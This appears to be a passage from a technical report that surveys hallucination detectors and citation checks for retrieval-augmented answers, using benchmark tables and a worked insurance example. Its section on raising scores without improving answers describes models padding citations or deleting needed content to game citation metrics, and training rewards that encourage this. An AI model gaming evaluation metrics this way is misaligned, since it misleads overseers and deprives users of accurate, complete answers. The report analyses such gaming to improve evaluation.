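Bouke tested the probability gap, which measures how much less likely a sentence becomes without the source, against five other checkers on the same sentences from three datasets. The RAGTruth portion had 1,591 test sentences, 213 of them unsupported. TofuEval supplied meeting summaries, and RAGBench supplied short answers to factual questions. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes RAGBench as about 100,000 examples drawn from twelve datasets.

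| AUC for single sentences | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability gap, no training | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Gap with extra features and a small trained classifier | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| Entailment classifier | 0.721 | 0.727 | 0.636 |
| ContextCite, which traces text to parts of the source | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| AlignScore, a trained checker | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
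| MiniCheck, a trained checker | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Judge model with 14 billion parameters | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The judge model ranked sentences best on all three sets. MiniCheck came second on RAGTruth and TofuEval, and on RAGTruth it used about 1/28 of the judge's computation per sentence. On RAGBench, the judge was well ahead of the other methods. The gap did badly there because a model can often produce short factual answers from memory, but that does not explain why the checkers that compare the text directly also did badly.

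The gap takes the least computation with a scoring model of 1.5 billion parameters, but its AUC on RAGTruth then falls to 0.717. MiniCheck is far more accurate than that version and takes only about 1.7 times as much computation. The gap's main advantage is that nobody has to train a checker or collect labelled examples. Adding the gap features to the weaker checkers raised their AUC on RAGTruth by 0.03 to 0.07, but did not improve the judge or the version of MiniCheck that read the whole source.

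Bouke also used the gap to predict whether an answer contained any unsupported sentence. On RAGTruth, scoring each answer by its worst sentence gave an AUC of 0.814, while averaging its sentences' scores gave 0.736.

### Whole answers on the revised labels

Yu and colleagues compared their checker, RT4CHART, with four others on RAGTruth++ (the 408 answers from Blue Guardrails) and RAGTruth-Enhance. An answer counts as flawed if it contains at least one unsupported claim.

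| Detector | RAGTruth++ precision | Recall | F1 | RAGTruth-Enhance precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RT4CHART | 0.845 | 0.718 | 0.776 | 0.781 | 0.920 | 0.845 |
| Vectara | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.424 | 0.894 | 0.608 | 0.724 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.921 | 0.233 | 0.371 | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.681 |
| MetaQA | 0.941 | 0.216 | 0.352 | 0.853 | 0.102 | 0.182 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.843 | 0.143 | 0.244 | 1.000 | 0.167 | 0.286 |

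RT4CHART found far more of the flawed answers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MetaQA and SelfCheckGPT, which Yu and colleagues had to adapt because neither was designed to check an answer against supplied documents. Vectara's low recall on RAGTruth++ may be partly due to its threshold. None of its flags there was wrong, so an operator could have set it to flag more answers.

The F1 scores on RAGTruth-Enhance are inflated because so many of its answers are flawed. The revised labels contain 1.68 times as many flawed answers as the original labels, or roughly 60% of the set. A program that flagged every answer would have an F1 of about 0.75, higher than Vectara's.

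RT4CHART normally uses GPT-4o mini as its judge, which costs about one US cent per answer. With the stronger GLM-4.7, its F1 rose to 0.887 on RAGTruth++ but fell to 0.795 on RAGTruth-Enhance. On the second set it flagged about nine in ten answers, catching 99.2% of the flawed ones with a precision of 0.663.

Even with its default judge, RT4CHART wrongly flagged roughly 40% of the sound answers in RAGTruth-Enhance. Suppose that only 5% of the answers from an insurer's assistant are flawed, which is close to GPT-4's rate on RAGTruth's questions under the original labels. If RT4CHART's error rates carried over, it would catch 46 of the 50 flawed answers in every 1,000 but also flag about 380 of the 950 sound ones, so only about one flag in nine would be right.

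Locating unsupported text is harder than detecting that an answer contains some. On RAGTruth-Enhance, RT4CHART located unsupported text with an F1 of 0.475, and LettuceDetect with an F1 of 0.419. RT4CHART often marks a whole sentence when only a few words are wrong, so 60% of the text it marked was supported. LettuceDetect marked text more precisely but missed 71% of the unsupported text.

RT4CHART also identified contradictions in only 41% of the answers that contained them. An insurer that wanted a separate, stricter rule for wrong deadlines could not rely on the checker's labels to trigger it.

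### "Zero hallucination" and a matching program

Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, describe a six-layer protection system made by the company FlowX.AI. The title refers to the aim of the whole system, which is that no unsupported answer should reach a user unnoticed. The researchers tested a simplified version of one part, a program that checks whether the answer's values match the source exactly or closely and whether sums add up.

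On RAGTruth's 2,700 test answers, with the original labels, the program found 84.2% of the flawed answers but also flagged nearly two-thirds of the sound ones, so its precision was 41.5%. The last column below gives the score for flagging every answer, calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Task | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if every answer is flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
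| Answers to questions | 0.207 | 0.912 | 0.338 | 0.30 |
| News summaries | 0.266 | 0.475 | 0.341 | 0.37 |
| Descriptions from records | 0.654 | 0.952 | 0.776 | 0.78 |

The matching program ranks descriptions written from structured records somewhat better than it ranks text from the other two tasks, though not well. Its AUC was 0.667 for the descriptions and about 0.57 for the other tasks. Răduță and colleagues regard matching as a strong signal for the descriptions, but its F1 of 0.776 does not support that. Flagging every description would give an equally high F1, so the AUC is better evidence.

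Răduță and colleagues also simulated a system that withholds the half of the answers with the weakest match to their sources. Of the remaining answers, 24% contained a labelled error, compared with 35% before any were withheld. The researchers acknowledge that some errors will always get through and that they did not test all six layers together.

Judge models did much better than the matching program on the same answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an AUC of 0.846 and GPT-5.4-mini had 0.843, while the program had 0.640. Averaging the program's score with either judge's made the ranking slightly worse. Both judges are small, inexpensive models, so larger 2026 models may do better.

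### One detector on six test sets

In September 2026, Guo, Deng and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities (*Just Ask Jev*). They asked it essentially the same question in six tests of unsupported content, and its AUC ranged from 0.617 to 0.976.

| Test set | Items | Failures | Source of the labels | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM-AggreFact, longer conversations | 148 | 139 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.617 |
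| LLM-AggreFact, set A | 150 | 70 | Existing dataset labels | 0.755 |
| RAGTruth | 300 | 158 | GPT-4o | 0.788 |
| SummEdits, based on edited summaries | 300 | 129 | Existing dataset labels | 0.859 |
| LLM-AggreFact, set B | 150 | 65 | Existing dataset labels | 0.886 |
| RAGTruth, longer conversations | 116 | 12 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.976 |

The highest AUC was measured on 12 failures and 104 sound items. Each failure accounts for one-twelfth of the pairs of failures and sound items that AUC compares, so the AUC would have dropped by about 0.08 if one failure had ranked below every sound item instead of near the top. The labels also came from a language model. Jev ranked the items in this set well but classified them poorly at the default threshold of 0.5, where its F1 was only 0.522.

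The lowest score is just as unreliable, since that set has only nine sound items. The four sets in between are more informative, and their scores still range from 0.755 to 0.886.

Some of these test sets also differ from the published benchmarks they are named after. Llama 3.2, a small model, wrote new answers for the two RAGTruth sets, so the original human labels do not apply to them. In LLM-AggreFact sets A and B, Llama 3.2 first judged whether each claim was supported, and Jev had to recognise when that verdict was wrong. Llama was wrong on 70 of the 150 claims in set A, barely better than chance, so an insurer cannot assume that every small general-purpose model can serve as its judge.

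### Artificial errors and customers' errors

Researchers sometimes create errors for testing by altering correct answers, and these errors appear to be easier to find than real ones. In *Deepchecks*, Gerner, Madvil and colleagues (2026) tested their company's product on three public datasets with artificial errors and on two sets of real answers that clients had labelled. Each set had 100 examples, half good and half bad, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

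| Accuracy | Three public sets | Technical support | Job candidates' histories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deepchecks | 0.94–0.96 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| LangSmith, using GPT-4o | 0.84–0.96 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Ragas, using GPT-4o | 0.59–0.78 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

Deepchecks was testing its own product, so the ranking of the three tools deserves some suspicion. The drop on clients' data is more believable because it also affects Deepchecks. Part of the drop may come from the labels. The clients judged answers by their own needs, which a general checker has no information about, and an answer had to be correct as well as supported to count as good.

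### Why answers without sources scored highest

DeepEval's faithfulness metric counts only contradictions, so the medical answers that Bal and Puhan tested scored higher with no sources (0.978) than with them (0.893 to 0.902).

The insurer's answer about the burst pipe, with three supported claims, one contradicted and one unmentioned, shows the effect.

| Scoring rule | With both sources | With no sources |
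| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of claims not contradicted | 4 of 5, or 80% | 5 of 5, or 100% |
| Share of claims supported | 3 of 5, or 60% | 0 of 5, or 0% |

Removing the evidence improves the first score and reduces the second to zero. In the medical study, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the 95% confidence interval without sources (0.965 to 0.990) lies entirely above the intervals for all five search methods. But the answers without sources were much less relevant to the question, scoring 0.287, compared with 0.658 to 0.701 for answers with sources.

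The faithfulness score also did not separate good searches from bad ones. Relevance scores for the retrieved passages ranged from 0.671 to 0.852 across the five methods, while faithfulness stayed within one percentage point. Bal and Puhan attribute the stable faithfulness scores to their instructions, which told the model to use only the retrieved passages. But a metric that does not count unsupported additions might also give stable scores, and the study provides no way to distinguish between these explanations.

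An operator can test for this fault in a few minutes by running the checker on some ordinary answers with the sources removed. Under the strict rule, the scores should drop sharply.

### Where checks fail

**Paraphrase.** None of these studies separately measures how often a checker rejects a claim because it is worded differently from the source. The matching program provides indirect evidence, since accepting close matches and checking sums raised its F1 only from 0.551 to 0.556. It also ranked free-text answers little better than chance. Judge models handle rewording better but can miss a change in certainty. Yu and colleagues report that RT4CHART sometimes treats a cautious statement in the source as equivalent to a firm one in the answer.

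The new RAGTruth-Enhance labels include 900 numerical and logical errors, which shows how often people overlook such mistakes. Yu and colleagues give no separate recall for these errors, so their results don't show how often the detectors miss them.

**Claims that combine several passages.** Checkers do better when they can read the whole source at once. On RAGTruth, MiniCheck's AUC rose from 0.792 when it read the source in pieces to 0.831 when it read it whole, and AlignScore's rose from 0.765 to 0.791. Bouke did not mark which sentences needed evidence from more than one place, so some of the gain may have come from clearer context. LLM-AggreFact cannot show whether reading the whole source helps with claims that combine passages, because *MiniCheck* assumes that a single document is enough to support each claim.

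RAGTruth's sources average 381 words and the longest has 1,749, so good results on it reveal little about how well a check would work on a 60-page policy. All of Bouke's methods did worst on RAGBench, which had the longest sources, about a quarter of which were cut off at 1,800 tokens. But RAGBench also had the short factual answers, so the test can't show how much each contributed to the poor results. Splitting sources into smaller passages lowered RT4CHART's F1 on RAGTruth-Enhance, which was between 0.743 and 0.777 with passages of 15 sentences and between 0.830 and 0.840 with passages of 25 or 35. Answers based on longer sources can also contain more errors. In RAGTruth's news summaries, Niu and colleagues counted 0.29 errors per summary for the shortest third of the articles and 0.44 for the longest third, though the other two tasks showed no such trend.

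**Errors shared by the judge and the model that wrote the answer.** Răduță and colleagues argue that a judge model finds the same falsehoods plausible as the model it checks, but did not measure this. Their two judges had nearly identical AUCs, so they were about equally accurate, but this doesn't show whether they missed the same answers. Bal and Puhan used GPT-4o mini to write the answers and to judge them. They call this a risk, but had no second judge with which to estimate its effect.

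Guo and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They tested Jev on ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks and privacy violations. Its median AUC was 0.949 on 20 benchmarks with unvalidated labels, most of which came from language models, and 0.872 on eight benchmarks whose labels followed from known answers or had been compared with human judgements. The score may be higher on the 20 benchmarks because language models agree with one another more than with the truth, or because those benchmarks are easier.

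RAGTruth would allow a more direct test, because people labelled the errors in six models' answers to the same tasks. Researchers could have each of those models judge all the answers and check whether it misses a larger share of the errors in its own answers than in the other models' answers.

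## Checking that every claim that needs a citation has one

Sentence (b) of the insurer's answer gives the customer 60 days to file and cites nothing. A support check catches the wrong deadline by comparing the sentence with Source 1. A citation check can flag the same sentence without opening a source, because it looks only for missing citations. It has three steps: decide which sentences need a citation, work out which claims each citation marker covers, and count the missing citations.

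### Which sentences need a citation

*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write research reports and rewarded it partly for its citations. When a sentence has no citation, a judge model reads the user's question, the whole answer and the sentence, and decides whether a citation is missing. The judge should mark one as missing if the sentence introduces a concrete factual claim, a research result, a detail about a dataset or model, a number, a comparison or an attribution, but not if the sentence only introduces a topic, makes a transition, restates the question or sums up claims that already have citations.

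Under this rule all four of the insurer's sentences need a citation, and "I hope this helps" does not. Other sentences that an assistant might write are harder to place:

| Sentence | Needs a citation under the rule? | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Leaking water can damage floors." | Yes, it is a factual claim | The insurer's records may not mention it |
| "Your pipe burst on 1 March, so you must file by 31 March." | Yes, it gives a date | No single source supports it |
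| "On a repair bill of 6,200 euros, you would pay 1,200 yourself." | Yes, it gives a number | One of the figures comes from the customer |
| "So your damage is covered." | No, if it sums up cited claims | A summary can go further than the claims |
| "Photograph the damage before you clean up." | Unclear | The rule does not mention advice |

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) takes the strictest position on common knowledge. It requires a source for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because a model can get such statements wrong and readers differ in what they find obvious. It exempts only statements about the system itself and questions to the user. But the paper studied search engines, which can find a web page for almost anything. An insurer's assistant can cite only the insurer's documents, so the insurer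 could reasonably exempt general knowledge that has no bearing on the policy, the customer's records or money.

The filing date needs two citations, one to the policy for the 30 days and one to the customer's own file for 1 March. A check that tests each citation alone would reject both. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports this problem with a system that writes research reports. Versions of the system scored between 56% and 61% accuracy on a benchmark that tests citations one at a time. When the researchers judged all the citations for a claim together, accuracy was about 90%, though they sampled only 20 cases.

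*CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) instructs its judge model to accept arithmetic, unit conversions and rounding that start from the cited source. Under that rule, a citation to Source 1 could cover the 1,200 euros. But the 6,200 euros came from the customer's message, so the judge also needs the conversation as input.

"So your damage is covered" needs no citation if it follows sentence (a). "So your damage is fully covered" looks like a similar summary but omits the 5,000 euro limit. The method for scoring research reports in *Thomson* (2026) would catch this difference. If the evidence in a claim's own paragraph neither supports nor contradicts it, a judge model checks whether the claim follows from claims the system has already verified.

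The check should also leave sentences that need no citation out of the count. DeepRubric gives such a sentence full marks when it has no citation. Suppose an answer contains four transitions and six factual claims, five of them with good citations. Leaving out the transitions gives a score of 5 of 6, or 83%. Giving them full marks raises the score to 9 of 10, or 90%, and adding six more transitions would raise it to 94%.

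### Which claims a marker covers

Each marker in the insurer's answer sits inside the sentence it belongs to. Models often put one at the end of a paragraph instead:

"Burst pipes are covered up to 5,000 euros. You must file within 30 days. Pipes over 20 years old are excluded (Source 1)."

The marker could cover the last sentence or all three. Source 1 supports only the first two sentences, so the choice makes a large difference:

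| Reading | Sentences with a citation | Sentences that their citation supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last sentence only | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| All three sentences | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Liu and colleagues recognised the ambiguity and used the narrow reading, in which a citation belongs only to the sentence that contains it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) used the wide reading, in which a program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, because models commonly use one reference for several related claims.

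The narrow reading would count the 30-day deadline in this paragraph as uncited, even though a customer who opened Source 1 would find it there. But the wide reading can hide a missing citation. If the insurer's original answer were one paragraph and the program treated sentences (b) and (c) as a passage, the marker in (c) would also cover (b). The wrong deadline would then count as cited, with another customer's claims file as its source.

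A program can match each citation to the text it covers without guessing if the model marks where each cited claim begins and ends. Zhu and colleagues have their model put a tag before and after each cited passage, and they treat everything outside the tags as uncited. The model can still put the tags in the wrong place, but an employee reviewing the answer can see which words it tagged for each citation.

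### Two ways to count

The plain formula gives credit for any citation:

plain completeness = claims needing a citation that have one ÷ claims needing a citation.

The strict formula gives credit only when the cited sources support the claim:

strict completeness = claims needing a citation that their cited sources support ÷ claims needing a citation.

If each sentence counts as one claim, the insurer's answer scores 3 of 4 on the plain formula, because only (b) lacks a citation. It scores 2 of 4 on the strict formula, because Source 1 does not support (d). Splitting sentence (c) into its two claims changes the scores to 4 of 5 and 3 of 5.

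Once the claims that need a citation have been identified, a program can compute the plain score almost instantly. The strict score also requires a verdict on each cited claim, reached by the same methods as a support check, except that the judge may use only the cited source. If the model had cited Source 2 for the 5,000 euro limit, the sentence would still pass a support check, because Source 1 supports it and is among the documents, but the strict formula would count it as a failure.

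Removing sentence (c), which discloses Lena Vogt's number, improves the answer but lowers the plain score from 75% to 67% and the strict score from 50% to 33%. An insurer should therefore apply the personal-data check first and then score what remains.

### Citation recall and its successors

The strict formula dates from 2023, when researchers called it citation recall. Liu and colleagues had 34 people assess how four search engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat) answered 1,450 queries. On average, the cited pages fully supported 51.5% of the sentences.

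A month later, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the measure in a benchmark called ALCE. For a sentence *s* with a set of cited passages *C*,

recall(*s*) = 1 if *C* is not empty and the passages in *C*, joined together, entail *s*; otherwise 0.

An entailment classifier judges each sentence, and an answer's score is the average over its sentences. Gao and colleagues did not filter out sentences that need no citation, because they found that almost every sentence needed one. On questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, about half the answers from the best models of the time were not fully supported by their citations.

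No single measure has replaced citation recall, but later work has changed it in several ways. Many checks now count claims instead of sentences. *ALiiCE* (2024) shows a fault in scoring by sentence, using an example sentence with two claims and two citations. The first citation supports both claims, and the second supports only one. ALCE's companion measure for irrelevant citations therefore treats the second as redundant, even though it is a reasonable source for that claim.

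Many systems have also replaced entailment classifiers with judge models, some of which give partial credit. DeepRubric's judge gives a cited claim 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support. It counts a claim as fully supported if the source backs most of the information in it, which is a looser standard than the 2023 one. *CompareDR* (2026) instructs its judge to label claims without a citation separately from claims with weak or contradictory citations. The judge also gives a second verdict on whether the claim holds up against all the available evidence. Good evidence found elsewhere can improve the second verdict, but it doesn't change the label for a missing citation.

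Scores on these newer measures are not comparable with the 51.5%. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) reports a related score called claim coverage for systems that write research summaries. A search agent using Claude scored 0.760, while OpenAI's DeepResearch scored below 0.60. Human-written texts also scored rather low, which *DeepScholar-Bench* attributes to the measure underestimating how verifiable human writing is.

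### How often citations are missing

Eswaran and colleagues gave five models search and data tools and asked them 198 questions about cryptocurrencies from real users. A judge model extracted the factual claims from each answer and counted how many had a citation. In a separate check, it looked for claims not supported by anything the tools had returned.

| Model | Claims with a citation | Claims with no basis in the retrieved material |
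| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 4.7 | 97.14% | 1.22% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.69% | 1.51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.50% | 1.55% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 89.88% | 5.49% |
| Qwen 235B | 86.95% | 1.76% |

Eswaran and colleagues call the first measure "citation preciseness", which is easy to confuse with citation precision, their term for the share of cited claims whose citations are correct. GLM 4.7's 97% is for preciseness, so it does not mean that 97% of its citations were correct. The judge has to decide which uncited claims need a citation, because its instructions include no rule like DeepRubric's.

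A missing citation is a poor sign that a model invented something. Qwen left 13% of its claims uncited, but fewer than 2% had no basis in the retrieved material. Even if all the invented claims were uncited, more than four in five of the uncited claims would still have had a source. GPT OSS 120B cited slightly more of its claims than Qwen but invented three times as many.

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*. They collected 171,264 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, donated by 613 people, and also sent 1,000 prompts to models from the same four companies. A language model split each answer that used web search into stand-alone claims, much as a support check does, but its instructions also counted opinions and predictions as claims. A judge model then compared each claim with the pages cited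 immediately after it, the other pages cited in the answer, and the pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite.

The pages cited immediately after a claim supported it in 30% to 46% of cases, depending on the platform and setting. These are probably percentages of all claims in the answers, because Amani and colleagues introduce the measure that way and give the remaining shares on the same basis. However, when they report the range, they describe it as a share of grounded claims, meaning those that some cited or retrieved page supports. If that description is correct and a fifth of all claims were ungrounded, the range would be 24% to 37% of all claims.

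On either reading, the figure is not directly comparable with the *CryptoAnalystBench* scores. It counts only claims that are both cited and supported, and its denominator includes opinions and other statements that may need no source. It also uses a fairly narrow rule for matching citations to claims, and many of the claims it didn't count were supported by a citation elsewhere in the same answer.

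Amani and colleagues report that the judge agreed with the majority vote of three human annotators 93% of the time. This figure covers only the verdicts on whether claims were supported, so it does not show whether the model extracted the right claims. It also comes from just 30 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 98%. The annotators agreed with one another 78% of the time, and their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was only 0.167.

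The study also found two kinds of missing citation. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of all claims were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. At least another 15% to 20% weren't supported by any of the pages. In the ChatGPT conversations, a judge model rated the accuracy of claims supported only by uncited pages at an average of 3.33 out of 5, close to the 3.47 for claims followed directly by a supporting citation. Unsupported claims averaged 2.84. For the insurer, a correct deadline without a citation needs a citation to Source 1, and an invented exclusion without one needs to be removed.

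Citations can also disappear during editing. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) had research systems revise their own reports. After one system, Sonar DR, reflected on its drafts, 68% of its revised reports contained no citations. A citation check should therefore run on the final version of an answer.

### Raising the score without improving the answer

Suppose sentence (b) gave the right deadline, "You have 30 days to file", but still had no citation. The insurer wants every sentence to have a citation. The table shows several ways to respond, and its last column gives the share of citations that support their sentence.

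| Change to the answer | Plain | Strict | Citations that support their sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Cite Source 2 for the deadline | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Delete the deadline | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Cite both sources for every sentence | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| Cite Source 1 for the deadline | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

All four changes reach 100% on the plain score. Citing Lena Vogt's claims file for the deadline is useless to the customer, and it correctly earns no credit on the strict score. But the proper repair in the last row gets the same strict score as citing both sources everywhere. Liu and colleagues gave an extreme example of such over-citation, an answer that cites every page on the internet for each sentence, and measured the accuracy of citations separately for that reason.

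Deletion is harder to catch because it raises or preserves all three scores while removing something the customer needs. Gao and colleagues tested an extreme case, using the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and citing that result. The citation scores were nearly perfect, and only a separate measure of whether the answer covered the question revealed the problem. They also had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. On one dataset this raised average citation recall from 73.6% to 84.8%, but the share of expected answers found went from 40.4% to 40.2%.

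A model can learn these habits if its training rewards them. DeepRubric's reward includes a small bonus for using up to six different valid sources. Going from one source to six adds at most about 0.013 to a total reward of 1, if the spread of citations stays the same. More seriously, an uncited claim that needs a citation already scores zero for content, so attaching an irrelevant source doesn't lower that score and may earn part of the bonus. An insurance answer may have only one relevant document, and a target of six would push the model towards adding unnecessary citations. *A Tale of Two Graphs* also warns that duplicate and low-quality sources can inflate a report's citation score while adding little information.

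The research assistant Asta, from the institute Ai2, offers an alternative to padding and deletion. According to *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026), it labels claims it wrote without relevant retrieved passages as "LLM memory". An insurer could use a similar label for general advice about wet floors and count those sentences separately. The insurer should not accept the label on a deadline or an exclusion, because the customer needs those terms from the policy itself, not from the model's memory.

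## Checking that cited sources exist and support the claim

Sentence (d) cites Source 1 for the claim that the policy excludes pipes over 20 years old, so it passes a check for missing citations. The system has to examine the source to find the fault, and it can do this with four tests. The table lists them in order of the work they require, starting with the least.

| Test | What it needs | A fault it catches | A fault it misses | Sentence (d) |
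| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The link or reference resolves | One web request or lookup | An invented web address | A real address that belongs to another work | Pass |
| The page is the work named | Its title, authors and date | A real paper's identifier under an invented title | A real work on the wrong subject | Pass |
| The page is on the topic | Part of the text and a judge model | A car insurance policy cited for burst pipes | A relevant page that doesn't contain the claim | Pass |
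| The page supports the claim | The full text and a closer judgement | An invented exclusion | An exception in a document the judge didn't read | Fail |

The last test measures citation support, the share of an answer's citations whose source supports the claim they are attached to. The insurer's answer has three citations, and their sources support the claims in sentences (a) and (c) but not (d), so citation support is 2 of 3, or 67%. The other three tests take less work but would pass all three citations.

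The first two tests are very easy for the insurer to run. Its assistant cites from a short numbered list, so a program only has to confirm that the list contains a Source 1. But assistants that cite web pages or scientific papers can cite ones that never existed.

### Dead links and invented links

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) measured how often these systems hallucinate references. They collected the web addresses from ten systems' answers to 100 research questions in English and Chinese. Eight systems were language models with web search, and two were deep research agents, which search many times and write long reports.

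A program requested each address. If the request failed, the program looked for an old copy of the page in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. If it found a copy, Rao and colleagues treated the address as a dead link to a page that once existed. Otherwise, they treated the address as invented.

| System | Addresses | Failed to open | Dead | Invented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
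| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 402 | 8.7% | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o | 387 | 8.8% | 0% | 8.8% |
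| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

All ten systems date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The two research agents together invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the other eight systems. But the agents' combined rate mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the two agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent had one of the lowest rates in the study.

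Rao and colleagues call their figures for invented addresses lower bounds, which is doubtful. A real page counts as invented if it has gone offline and the Wayback Machine never archived it, which pushes the estimate up. Leaving out addresses that refused the program's request pushes it down, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

In a second test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions written by experts in 32 fields. Of 168,021 web addresses, 8.2% failed to open. The rate was 5.4% in business and 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine. Rao and colleagues took these addresses from the search tools' records, so the failures may reflect outdated search indexes more than addresses the models made up.

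Websites often refuse automated visitors. Between 7% and 17% of the addresses in the second test, depending on the model, returned code 403 ("access forbidden"), and many belonged to academic publishers. Rao and colleagues opened 600 uncertain addresses in a real browser. About a third displayed normally, 57% led to a paywall or another block on a working site, and only 11% were dead. A check should therefore have a third verdict, "could not verify", for pages it cannot open. Paywalls also obstruct the later tests. Rao and colleagues cite a benchmark on which a checker was almost perfect with accessible sources but only 66% to 80% accurate with paywalled ones.

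While it writes, a model can check the web addresses it cites with a small program called urlhealth. The program labels each address live, dead, probably invented or unknown, and the model can then replace the bad ones. On 435 questions, the share of bad addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The detailed results for GPT-5.1 look worse, with 0.6% of addresses dead and another 1.8% probably invented. These percentages may include addresses that the model proposed and later dropped. The status of 10% to 20% of each model's addresses remained unknown. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the program but kept proposing addresses the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final addresses were bad. The method tests only whether an address opens, so a model could replace an invented address with a live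 page that does not support the claim.

### Matching the page to the reference

In early 2026, the company GPTZero reported 100 invented references in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. According to *Hallucination Detector* (2026), some of them combined real identifiers with unrelated work or mixed titles and other details from several real papers. Checking only that each web address opens would miss a real identifier under the wrong title, because the link works, although Rao and colleagues believe this check would catch every kind of invented reference in the set. To catch that mismatch, a program has to compare the title, authors and year in the reference with those on the linked page or in a library database.

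These comparisons raise many false alarms. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), the ICLR 2026 conference screened submissions with an automated reference checker and reported a significant false positive rate. In *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), researchers examined 464 suspicious references in computing education papers and confirmed only 30 as invented. They judged conservatively, so they may have missed some. Still, a failed match is weak evidence that a reference is invented, because the reference may contain a typing error or the database may lack the work.

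*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that papers posted to four large repositories in 2025 contained at least 146,932 invented references. According to the paper, real citations that don't support their claims are more common and harder to detect. Sentence (d) has a citation of this kind.

### Working links, relevant pages and unsupported facts

Onweller and colleagues ran the first, third and fourth tests on web reports by 14 models. Their parser, an ordinary program, first pairs each claim with its citations. It removes blocks of code, which might contain text that looks like a citation, and turns the rest into a tree of headings, paragraphs and links. It then finds citations in several formats, expands ranges such as 1–3 into separate references, merges duplicate addresses and splits the text into sentences.

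The system then downloads every cited page. A judge model reads up to 5,000 characters of it to decide whether the page covers the same topic as the claim. The model separately checks the claim's facts, numbers and dates against the page. Contradicted, absent and uncertain facts all count as failures. The table shows eight of the 14 models.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Facts supported |
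| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-5.4's citations nearly always led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim less than half the time. Onweller and colleagues count blocked and paywalled pages as failures, so their link scores aren't comparable with those of Rao and colleagues.

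They also varied the number of searches and other tool calls that two models could make.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

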